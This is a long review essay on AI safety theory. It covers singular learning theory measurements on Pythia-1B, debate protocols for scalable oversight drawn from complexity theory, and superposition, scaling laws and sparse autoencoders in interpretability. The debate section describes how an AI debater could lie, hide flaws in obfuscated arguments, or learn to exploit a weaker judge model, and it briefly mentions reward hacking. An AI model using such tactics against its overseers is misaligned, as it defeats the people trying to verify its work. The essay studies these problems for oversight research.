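Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, ran a more direct test. They studied how Pythia-1B, a language model whose developers released 154 snapshots from its training, closes nested brackets. First they disabled or altered parts of the model to find which of its 144 components it uses for this task. Then they measured the geometry of the loss around each component and compared the two sets of results.

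At the end of training, ranking the components by estimated λ gave roughly the same order as ranking them by how much removing them changed the model's predictions (a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean an identical order). On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. During training, changes in the curvature of the loss around a component also correlated with changes in its importance, typically at 0.51. Most of this was a trend shared across the model, since comparing each component with the model's typical component instead gave 0.50.

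Ji and colleagues also found that the random steps in the usual sampling method moved each parameter by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimates did not describe the immediate surroundings of the trained network. When the settings were pulled back hard enough to prevent this, the result depended almost entirely on the pull. When they kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, ordinary curvature (the w² kind of rise) accounted for nearly all of the estimate, and the correction for w⁴ terms was typically about 0.03%. Statisticians could count steep and flat directions long before anyone estimated λ for a network. The more distinctive part of Watanabe's theory therefore made little measurable difference in this model, although they studied only one model and one artificial task.

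Better sampling may help. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared samplers on deep linear networks, whose true λ is known, and those that adapt their steps to each parameter did best. The comparison doesn't show how well these samplers would work on a language model.

### Bayesian learning, gradient descent and finite data

Watanabe's results concern a Bayesian learner, which weighs all possible parameter settings. But developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path from a random start and may never come near the setting with the lowest free energy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept this but argue that the theory has still been a useful guide.

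In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a set of regression problems. The networks first approached a solution that would work for any such problem, then moved to one that had memorised the problems in the training set. The general solution had the lower estimated learning coefficient, λ, so a Bayesian learner would move between the solutions in the same order as its data increased. In this experiment, gradient descent behaved as the theory suggests. The result also shows that a solution with low loss and high λ can generalise worse, so more training is not always safer.

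Some researchers deal with the difference by treating the surroundings of each point on the training path as if a Bayesian learner had arrived there. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes this approach and lists experiments that support it. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) applies the estimator to reinforcement learning, with regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) in place of loss. Experiments can make such extensions credible, but there is still no general proof that gradient descent follows free energy.

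The theory is also exact only in the limit of infinite data. According to *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, the errors at realistic amounts of data could be enormous for models with as many parameters as a neural network. A small example of how this can happen is a loss that exceeds its minimum by w⁴ + 0.0001w². The second term dominates once w is below 0.01, so strictly λ = 1/2. But at w = 0.01 the loss is only about 0.00000002 above its minimum, so a learner would behave as if λ were 1/4 until it had something like a hundred million examples.

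*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) raises a different objection, arguing that the theory does not explain generalisation at all. Skalse describes a learning machine that uses 15 parameters to represent fairly simple polynomials. It meets the theory's conditions, so meeting them cannot be what makes neural networks generalise well. One reader replied that it was unclear which polynomials had the lowest λ in this example. That may be so, but Skalse's general point is sound. λ measures simplicity relative to how a machine turns parameters into functions, which does not explain why low-λ functions are so often the right ones for real networks and data.

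### What safety researchers added to Watanabe's theory

Some of these papers had practical aims, and others had mixed ones. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues wanted to align AI systems, and Wang and colleagues wanted to repair a reward model. Lau and colleagues present the local learning coefficient as a measure of complexity and do not mention safety as a motive, although two of them worked at Timaeus, which applies the theory to AI safety.

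Singular learning theory is a substantive theory in Bunge's terms, but Watanabe did not develop it for AI safety. Later researchers added an estimator, which is an instrument, a record of training stages, which consists of measurements, and patterning, which is a method. The additions that come closest to theory are the local learning coefficient itself and a proof that estimates of susceptibility approach the true values under certain conditions. Wang and colleagues credit the proof to Elliott and Murfet.

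These additions went only a little beyond the concepts specialists already had. The local coefficient restricts Watanabe's definition to the area around one solution, and the estimator combines his earlier approximation of free energy with a standard sampling technique. Susceptibilities come from physics, where they describe how a material responds to a magnetic field. So far the case fits Bunge's account of where substantive theories come from.

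Whether the work counts as safety research or machine learning theory also matters little for this case. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the people doing it as sharing a goal with other deep learning theorists but using different tools. Their attempts to use Watanabe's theory have shown that it does not explain why λ sometimes falls during training or when gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner. An explanation of either would be new theory, but nobody has one yet.

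## Debate between AI systems and complexity theory

Unlike singular learning theory, theories of debate are operative in Bunge's sense, because they concern how people supervise AI systems. Safety researchers built them largely from complexity theory, which other people had developed for other purposes.

Training a model on people's ratings of its answers works only if the raters can recognise a good answer. Suppose a model drafts a contract hundreds of pages long, in which a misplaced comma could cost millions. An expert would have to read the whole document to give a single rating. On harder tasks, an expert might miss a flaw even after reading everything. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight.

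### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems by having them debate many times in front of a person. In each debate, both systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The person decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses.

The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, honesty is the best strategy in the game. Irving and colleagues regarded the claim as something to test for each kind of question. They compared the judge to a novice watching a game of Go. A novice can't tell whether a champion program's move is good, but if another copy of the program replies and the game continues to the end, the novice can count the score.

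A debate about prime numbers shows how a judge can settle a large question by checking something small. Suppose one system, the claimant, says that there are 7 primes below 16. There are only 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The claimant has to split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts have to add up to 7. At least one of them must be wrong. The other system, the challenger, names a half with a wrong count, and the claimant has to split that half in the same way:

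| Range in dispute | Claimant's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The claimant now has to claim that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. The judge has checked only a few additions and one number. For a range of a billion numbers, the debate would need only about 30 splits. A claimant who gives the correct total at the start can give correct counts at every split, so the judge will find no error.

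### NP and PSPACE

Complexity theorists sort problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They count a method as fast if its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. An exponential running time can double with every extra digit, which soon makes a method too slow to use.

P is the class of problems that a fast method can solve. NP is the class of problems for which a fast judge can check a written proof that the answer is yes. For example, it may be hard to work out whether a school can fit its exams into ten time slots without a clash, but anyone can check a finished timetable.

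PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. A written proof would have to include a reply to everything the opponent might do, so it could be far too long to read. But two perfect players can settle the question by playing one game.

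Irving and colleagues used these classes to describe what a fast judge can settle with different kinds of help:

| What the judge gets | When the answer is yes | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | The judge works out that it is yes | P |
| One written proof | Some proof convinces the judge | NP |
| A proof and one reply | Some proof convinces the judge whatever the reply | Σ₂P, one step above NP |
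| A debate that can be longer for longer questions | Some opening wins whatever the reply, given the best answer to that reply, and so on | PSPACE |

Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge for whom a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge is an algorithm that never makes a mistake. Most specialists believe that PSPACE contains much harder problems than NP, though nobody has proved it. Irving and colleagues called these arguments "analogies only" and did not expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

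### What complexity theorists already knew

The 2018 theorem used little new mathematics. Its proof is two sentences long and relies on a textbook result. In 1981 Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer studied the same kind of argument between players with unlimited computing power, in different terms. In 1997 Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian proved stronger results about competing provers and a fast judge.

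In an interactive proof, a judge questions a single powerful but untrusted prover. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE this way, so a second debater may seem unnecessary.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains why Shamir's result is not enough. The result applies to problems with an exact mathematical definition. When people judge a contract, part of the problem's definition is human judgement, which researchers can consult but can't write down as a program. Theorists call this a black box or an oracle. Shamir's theorem is false for computations that consult an arbitrary oracle, but the 2018 theorem about debate remains true.

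However, a second debater is not always necessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able systems, at least one of them truthful. They prove that a single prover is enough if the conclusion would stay the same even when a small fraction of the oracle's answers were wrong, because the judge can then check a few answers at random. They also cite a proof that no single-prover method works for every computation that consults an oracle.

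### The cost to the honest debater

Under the 2018 theorem, an honest debater may need exponential time. In the debate about primes, the claimant must know the correct count, and for large ranges even the best known method takes exponential time. If honest debating takes an infeasible amount of computation and lying does not, training will favour lying.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras limit how much computation the honest debater can use. They consider a task that takes T steps, some of which require human judgement. Their main result for consistent judges is that an honest debater needs only about T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however large T is.

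In this method, the claimant writes out every step of its work, the challenger points to one step as mistaken, and the judge checks only that step. The judge and debaters can also cross-examine separate copies of each system that don't know what the other copies have answered. The theorem has two demanding conditions. People must be able to check the whole argument step by step, given enough time, and the debaters must be able to predict what people would say about each step.

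People disagree, so a further theorem treats each human judgement as probabilistic. Suppose a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of a flaw. The claimant has to estimate what share of raters would agree about the flaw, say 75%. If the challenger objects, the judge asks raters, and the claimant wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

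This theorem requires that the conclusion not be too sensitive to such probabilities. If no judgement's probability shifts by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than K points. The number of human judgements then grows with K² instead of with the length of the task, but it can still be very large. For K = 1, the published protocol requires roughly 20 million judgements of the disputed step. A version of the proof that the researchers checked by computer uses different constants. The theorem shows how the number of judgements grows, which is useful for comparing methods, but a developer could not use it to plan how many judgements to collect.

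### Flaws that neither side can find

In some debates, both systems know that an argument is wrong but neither can say where. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes, and the claimant says that it is prime. The claimant divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none contains a factor. A fast test shows both systems that the number is not prime. But the challenger would have to find a factor to identify the false claim, and the security of much encryption depends on nobody being able to factor such numbers quickly.

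Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it arose in debate experiments. The 2023 protocol avoids it by making the claimant write out the complete argument, so debaters can no longer examine a small part of an argument that is too long to write out.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the challenger's task in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The claimant, called the prover, still divides its claim into sub-claims, but the challenger, called the estimator, only estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover then chooses an estimate to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low. If the prover is right about the direction, it earns a reward proportional to the error.

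Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither system can tell which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever sub-claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point. A prover therefore gains little from a flaw it can't find.

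The theorem requires an honest argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose 66 of 99 studies support a drug, and the conclusion is whatever the majority shows. It changes only if at least 17 of the 66, about a quarter, are wrong, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 studies support the drug, a single error changes the conclusion, and ρ is 50.

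For a debate with d levels of sub-claims, the theorem makes two statements:

- An honest prover that can answer every sub-claim correctly, and has a ρ-stable argument, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- For every prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward to p/ρ^(d+1) plus a small error, where p is the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The estimator needs a limited amount of extra computation.

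Together these give the prover a reason to answer correctly. The protocol rejects a true claim if the only honest argument for it is unstable. This excludes long chains of reasoning in which every step has to be right, such as many mathematical proofs. The estimator's extra computation also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each level. With ten sub-claims that factor is about a billion, so each level can have only a few sub-claims.

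The first version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Three complexity theorists found and fixed the error, joined the paper as authors, and later wrote a sequel.

### A limit on every protocol

The sequel, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The challenger can either choose a sub-claim to dispute or show that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the claimant loses.

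If the claimant says that 66 of 99 studies support the drug when a majority do not, at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. A challenger that picks one of the 66 at random has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false claim. If each claim rests on an argument of the same kind, three levels deep, the chance of following false claims down to the bottom level is at least about 1 in 64. About 300 debates would then expose the lie with 99% probability, although the bottom level contains nearly a million claims.

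The guarantee holds for each question separately, not only on average over many questions as in the 2025 theorem. Honesty is also the best strategy whatever the opponent does, whereas in the earlier protocol the right estimates depended on which prover the estimator faced.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. If the best argument for a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, such a protocol must consult human judgement on the order of ρ^d times to find a false sub-claim reliably. Like Shannon's limit on communication, this bound applies even to protocols that haven't been invented yet. Making debate work for more sensitive arguments will therefore require assumptions about how people judge.

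A practical question about judges' time has also led back to pure complexity theory. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how many bits of a debate a judge has to read. If a circuit of s logic gates can solve the problem, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough, or about 23 bits for a million gates, because the judge reads only the location of the alleged error and checks one gate.

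Proving that a problem in NP with n-bit questions requires at least log₂ n + 6 bits would therefore also prove that it needs at least 8n gates. The best lower bound proved so far for a problem in NP is about 5n gates, and improving it is a central open problem. So far this link only shows that the question about judges is hard to answer.

### Experiments with judges

The 2018 paper included one small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a network trained to recognise a digit from a few random pixels. Two programs saw the whole image, and each argued for a different digit by revealing one pixel at a time. The pixels were always genuine, so a program could mislead the judge only by choosing which ones to reveal. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels, and 88.9% with six pixels from a debate in which the program arguing for the wrong digit had to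 choose that digit in advance. Without that requirement, accuracy was 74.4%.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy, using weaker language models to judge stronger ones. In consultancy, a single system argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. Debate did better than consultancy on every type of task when the consultant was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

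*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes an experiment with people who already had opinions about COVID-19. After a debate, they judged 70.1% of factual claims correctly, while AI judges imitating people with various backgrounds and beliefs judged 78.5% correctly.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in all. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the subject. Each person chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

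| Judge and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate helped the human judges, but their 57.6% accuracy is a poor basis for training a model, since guessing would have scored 50%. Claude Sonnet 4's drop could be due to chance, but debate gave most of the AI judges no comparable benefit. A company that replaces human judges with cheaper models can't assume that debate will help the models as it helped people.

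Some evidence also counts against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders were as successful with falsehoods as with truths when people were unsure of the answer. Falsehoods were less successful only with people who were already confident of the truth. The persuaders had no opponent, so the result shows that people need help to spot a lie, but it doesn't show that a second system can provide that help.

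Debate may also get less reliable as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, all of which succeeded less often as the supervised system got stronger. Debate did best of the four for a given gap in ability between supervisor and system.

### From ideal debaters to trained models

None of these experiments directly tests the theorems. Carro and colleagues, for example, did not train their debaters, and their judges read whole exchanges instead of checking one decisive step. The experiments' results therefore don't refute the mathematics or confirm that its conditions hold.

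Most of the theorems show that a good strategy exists, but training may not find it. The 2025 proof builds its estimator by a procedure that nobody can run efficiently, because each step needs the correct answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could use the prover's average reward to check whether training had worked, since a prover that often answers wrongly can't get a high reward. This holds only against a good estimator, because a badly trained one might reward a dishonest prover as much as an honest one.

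Another difficulty is that, in the theorems, human judgement is the standard of truth, even though people may be uncertain. If people share a bias, debaters can learn to exploit it. Carro and colleagues describe recent experiments in which developers trained models by debate. In one, accuracy in mathematics rose, but the debaters learned to exploit the weaker model that judged them. In another, debate training reduced reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) compared with ordinary training on an AI system's ratings.

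The theorems are more useful for finding out what can go wrong. Training cannot enable a challenger to point out a flaw that it lacks the computing power to find, so developers who use the 2018 protocol have a reason to look for obfuscated arguments before these arguments cause harm. The lower bound in the sequel applies to trained models as well as ideal ones, just as Carnot's limit applies to real engines.

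### The three questions applied to debate

Irving and colleagues began with a practical aim, to train systems whose work people can't check, and the later papers begin from the same problem. This research also produced a theory, because its theorems cover every debate of a given form and explain why some forms fail. Unlike the operative theories Bunge described, this theory takes many of its theorems, not just its method, from an existing science.

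Specialists could derive the 2018 debate theorem directly from textbook results, so it did not go beyond existing theory. The 2023 paper added a new requirement, that arguing honestly must take a feasible amount of computation when the standard is human judgement, but its techniques were mostly familiar. It took the idea of limiting the computing power of both prover and judge from earlier work on checking computations done by untrusted machines.

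The case for new theory is strongest for the work since 2025, although much of that work is borrowed too. The estimator relies on a 2021 concept of predictions that an observer can't distinguish from the truth. Stability is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that complexity theorists already used. One could therefore call all of this work applied complexity theory.

The theorems follow from accepted mathematics, but so did Shannon's, and this doesn't settle whether they count as new theory. Specialists already had the mathematical components, but they had no protocol in which one side wins by being suitably uncertain, and no reason to look for one until safety researchers ran into arguments with hidden flaws. Even the people who devised the protocol got the definition of stability wrong at first, which suggests that the work was not a routine calculation. The recent work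 produced a modest amount of new theory, if the test is whether known methods would have led to it.

The theorems about debate are new theory about computation and contain nothing specific to neural networks. They would apply equally to two human experts arguing before a judge, if the experts met the theorems' conditions. Complexity theory can't be used to determine whether trained networks meet those conditions.

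## Superposition and the theory of neural scaling

Interpretability researchers try to read what a network computes internally, whereas a judge in a debate sees only what the AI systems say. They do this partly to find dangerous behaviour that tests might miss. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues hoped that researchers would one day be able to list every feature in a network. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. With a complete list, researchers could look for features involved in deceiving or manipulating people, including those behind forms of deception that nobody had thought to test for.

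This would be easier if each unit, or neuron, represented one feature. In networks that recognise images, some neurons respond to a single thing, such as a curve or a dog's snout. But many are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. In large language models, neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare. If a neuron responds to lies, Korean text and recipes, its activity doesn't show that the model is lying.

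### More features than dimensions

The activity of m neurons corresponds to a point in an m-dimensional space. Elhage and colleagues assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space. At most m directions in the space can all be perpendicular to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more than m features by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Because there are then more features than neurons, neurons respond to several features.

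Spaces with many dimensions have room for many such directions. Two random directions can each be represented by an arrow of length 1. Their overlap is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same. If we rotate the space so that the first arrow lies along the first axis, the overlap is the second arrow's first coordinate. The squares of that arrow's m coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square is 1/m on average. For m = 1,000, the average squared overlap is 0.001, so the typical overlap is about 0.03 and the typical angle is about 88 degrees.

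These small overlaps add up when many features are active at once. In m dimensions, if k other features are active at strength 1, the reading of a given feature is typically off by about √(k/m). With 1,000 dimensions, 10 active features cause an error of about 0.1, but 1,000 cause an error of about 1, as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs.

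### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of feature values and then recover it. In the simplest case, a network stores two features, A and B, in one number, h = A − B. It estimates A as h, or as zero if h is negative, and estimates B the same way from −h. If A is 0.8 and B is absent, it recovers both values exactly. If A is 0.8 and B is 0.5, h is 0.3, so the network estimates A as 0.3 and B as 0.

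If each feature appears independently in 1 input in 100, both appear in only 1 in 10,000, so sharing the number rarely causes an error. Ignoring B would cause an error in 1 input in 100.

The general version of the model is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x lists the n feature values, W compresses them into m numbers, Wᵀ expands them again, and b contains adjustable offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x′ and x, giving more weight to features that matter more. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how sparse the features were:

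| How often each feature is absent | What the network stores |
|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% of the time | The four most important features, as two pairs of opposites |
| 90% of the time | All five features, pointing to the corners of a pentagon |

Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 adds about 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour. A negative offset can cancel this interference, but it also lowers the readings of features that are present. Without ReLU, the network would never store more than two features, because the interference would add more error than storing the extra features would remove.

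In experiments with one or two dimensions, the best arrangement changed abruptly as Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity of the features and the importance of one of them. They compared this to a phase change, such as freezing. Vulnerability to adversarial examples (small input changes designed to cause errors) also more than tripled as superposition formed.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced several of the basic results. The Redwood group also found that the boundaries between arrangements moved a lot when they replaced ReLU with other activation functions. The toy results are therefore reliable, but one can't assume that a large language model has the same boundaries.

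### What came from compressed sensing

Researchers had suggested the idea before 2022 in studies of how networks represent words, and neuroscientists had long studied how groups of neurons can jointly represent things. The closest mathematics was compressed sensing, the theory of how to reconstruct a signal from fewer measurements than it has components.

Reconstruction is possible if the signal is sparse. When at most k of its n components are nonzero, it takes about k log(n/k) measurements, up to a constant factor. For a million features with 50 active at once, that is about 500 measurements. Elhage and colleagues used results of this kind to put an upper limit on how many features a layer could hold.

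But specialists in compressed sensing wanted to recover the whole signal, and could use powerful algorithms to do it. A neural network can use only a simple step to recover its features, but training can adjust their directions and drop features that are not worth the interference. Elhage and colleagues added an account of when training will drop a feature, give it a dimension of its own, or make it share dimensions with other features.

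### Storing features and computing with them

A network has to compute with its features as well as store them. In another of the 2022 experiments, networks with 40 neurons learned to output the absolute values of 100 features. The ordinary method needs two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, but when the features were sparse enough, the networks shared neurons between features.

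*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews theorems showing that computing requires much more width than storing. If only a few features are active at once, the width needed to store d features grows like log d. For certain families of logical tasks with d outputs, a network with a fixed number of layers and limited precision needs a width that grows at least as fast as √(d log d). This second bound applies to a design that must be able to handle every task in the family, so a network for one particular task may need less width.

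It is harder to establish that training produces such sharing. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, a network with 50 neurons seemed to compute 100 simple functions better than if it had computed 50 perfectly and ignored the rest. Other researchers then found that this advantage came from how the experiment mixed its inputs, and disappeared without the mixing. A third group removed the mixing and changed the training objective to penalise large errors more heavily. Their network did share its neurons, with 5 to 7 working on each function and each contributing to 10 to 12 functions. The training objective, as well as the sparsity of the features, evidently affects whether a network computes in superposition.

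### Why loss falls as models grow

Interpretability researchers developed the toy model to understand polysemantic neurons. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) used it to study scaling laws. A language model's loss typically falls as a power law when the model grows, so each doubling in size removes about the same fraction of the loss that can still be removed. Developers rely on this pattern to plan their models, but theorists disagree about why it holds.

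Liu and colleagues kept the toy model's design but made some features more common than others. They added a training setting that controlled how many features the network represented, then varied the network's width, m.

If superposition is weak, the network represents the most common features and drops the rest. The loss then comes from the dropped features, so it depends on how quickly frequencies fall from common features to rare ones. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^a, with a greater than 1, the loss of a network of width m is roughly proportional to 1/m^(a−1). The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do. For a = 1.2, doubling the width removes only about 13% of the loss.

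If superposition is strong, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between their directions. When one feature is active at strength 1, the network's reading of every other feature is off by roughly the overlap between the two directions. The loss counts squared errors, and the average squared overlap is about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. The feature frequencies hardly matter unless they are very uneven (a greater than about 1.5).

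Training can't do much better than random directions here. By a bound that Lloyd Welch published in 1974 in a paper on signals, the average squared overlap of r directions in m dimensions is at least

(r − m) / (m(r − 1))

For 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, this is 0.00098, barely less than the 0.001 of random directions.

### The test on real language models

Liu and colleagues compared this prediction with four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the language model head, the final part of the network, which gives every possible next token a score. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. They then fitted the loss with the formula

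L = C / m^α + L₀

where L₀ is the part that doesn't depend on the model's size. The fitted value of α was 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with a prediction of 1. They also inferred a value of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results for Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind.

Both exponents are close to the predicted value of 1, although neither margin of error includes it. The exponents are much better evidence for the theory than the overlaps, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so even an untrained head could pass that part of the test. Wider models in these families are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth should also affect the loss. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support a particular interpretation of the head but do not identify what makes the loss fall throughout the network. They suggest testing whether interference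 predicts how the loss changes when someone changes the model's width or the feature statistics.

The theory may also give developers a reason to make networks harder to interpret, even though it grew out of work on interpreting them. Elhage and colleagues considered building models without superposition because they would be easier to interpret, but expected them to perform worse. Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones.

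### Rival explanations

Most theorists trace the power law in the loss to power laws in the data. In their models, a network learns common skills or features first and rare ones later, so the exponent depends on how quickly their frequencies fall. This closely resembles what Liu and colleagues found under weak superposition, but they argue that language models represent far more features than these theories assume.

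Another explanation predicts the same exponent of 1 without superposition. If many parts of a network do the same task with independent errors, averaging their outputs makes the squared error fall in inverse proportion to their number. Liu and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to networks larger than their task requires. That may be right, but the fitted exponent alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

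### Extensions in 2026

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found that a narrow network drops some features even when all features are equally common. They trained toy networks on 10,000 features, with 50 active on average. As the width m increased, the networks represented more features, until at a critical width they represented all of them. Above that width the loss fell roughly as 1/m, having changed much more slowly below it. The critical width grows like k log(n/k), as in compressed sensing, where k is now the average number of active features. Guo and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of small models trained to imitate a large one. Below a critical width of the same form, the small models' loss stopped at a floor, which the study attributed to discarded features.

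*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to the course of training. In a toy model with superposition, loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to training time (an exponent of about 1), regardless of the feature frequencies. Without superposition, the exponent depended on those frequencies and could be as low as 0.09.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, proposed a formula for the whole loss:

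L = A / t^(1/3) + B / m + C / ℓ + L₀

Here t is training time, adjusted for the size of the training steps, m is the width and ℓ is the number of layers. They attribute only the second term to superposition. The first comes from the function that turns scores into probabilities, and the third from layers that average out one another's errors. When a developer divides computing power optimally between training time and model size, the three terms are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. Superposition would then account for a third of the loss that more computing power could remove.

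The formula fits published results for the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer models. But the Pythia models cover too small a range of sizes to test the width and depth terms well, and Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore say their hypothesis needs further verification. The exponent for training time is 1/3 here but roughly 1 in the toy model, so the toy result can't be applied directly to language models. Liu and Gore worked on all three of these papers, which extend the 2025 theory and are not independent replications of it.

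*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) instead studies overlap in how the whole network's output responds to its input. This may help answer the objection that the original test covered only the head.

### Sparse autoencoders

To read a network that stores features in superposition, researchers have to find the features' directions. A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activity of the first. It takes the m activity values and produces a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number has its own direction, and adding up the active directions should approximately reproduce the original activity. Training rewards accurate reproduction with few active directions. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a direction and try to work out what it represents. They have extracted millions of directions from language models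 this way.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders as a way to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike the examples used to build the detector. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, a much simpler method in which a researcher labels examples as harmful or harmless and finds the weighted sum of activity values that best separates them. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

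Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts, finding misleading correlations and spotting poor data. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say they were "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared when they looked harder for a good alternative. They did not rule out other uses. In the paper's preprint, they list earlier successes, including removing bias from a classifier and finding misaligned features in a model of people's preferences, but note that each study examined a single example.

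These tests don't show why the method fell short. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial data whose true features they knew. In the conference version, three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of these features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reproduce a network's activity fairly well from the wrong directions. Shi and colleagues add that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

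The poor results count against sparse autoencoders more than against the superposition hypothesis. The artificial data contained known features, so the failure to find them came from the autoencoders. Linear probes also work by finding a direction, so their success fits the assumption that networks represent concepts as directions. But a probe finds only a concept that somebody has labelled, so it doesn't help with forms of deception nobody has thought of.

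With their explanation of scaling, Liu and colleagues can predict how much interference a wider model will have without identifying any of its features. Even if the explanation is entirely right, a developer can't use it to find out whether a model is planning to deceive someone.

### Whether real features fit the picture

Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem, because they can also occur without it. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features. One feature raises the activity of both neurons equally, and the other raises the first neuron's activity and lowers the second's by the same amount. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features' directions are perpendicular and there are no more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether the directions overlap and whether the features can still be recovered,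 rather than by what individual neurons respond to.

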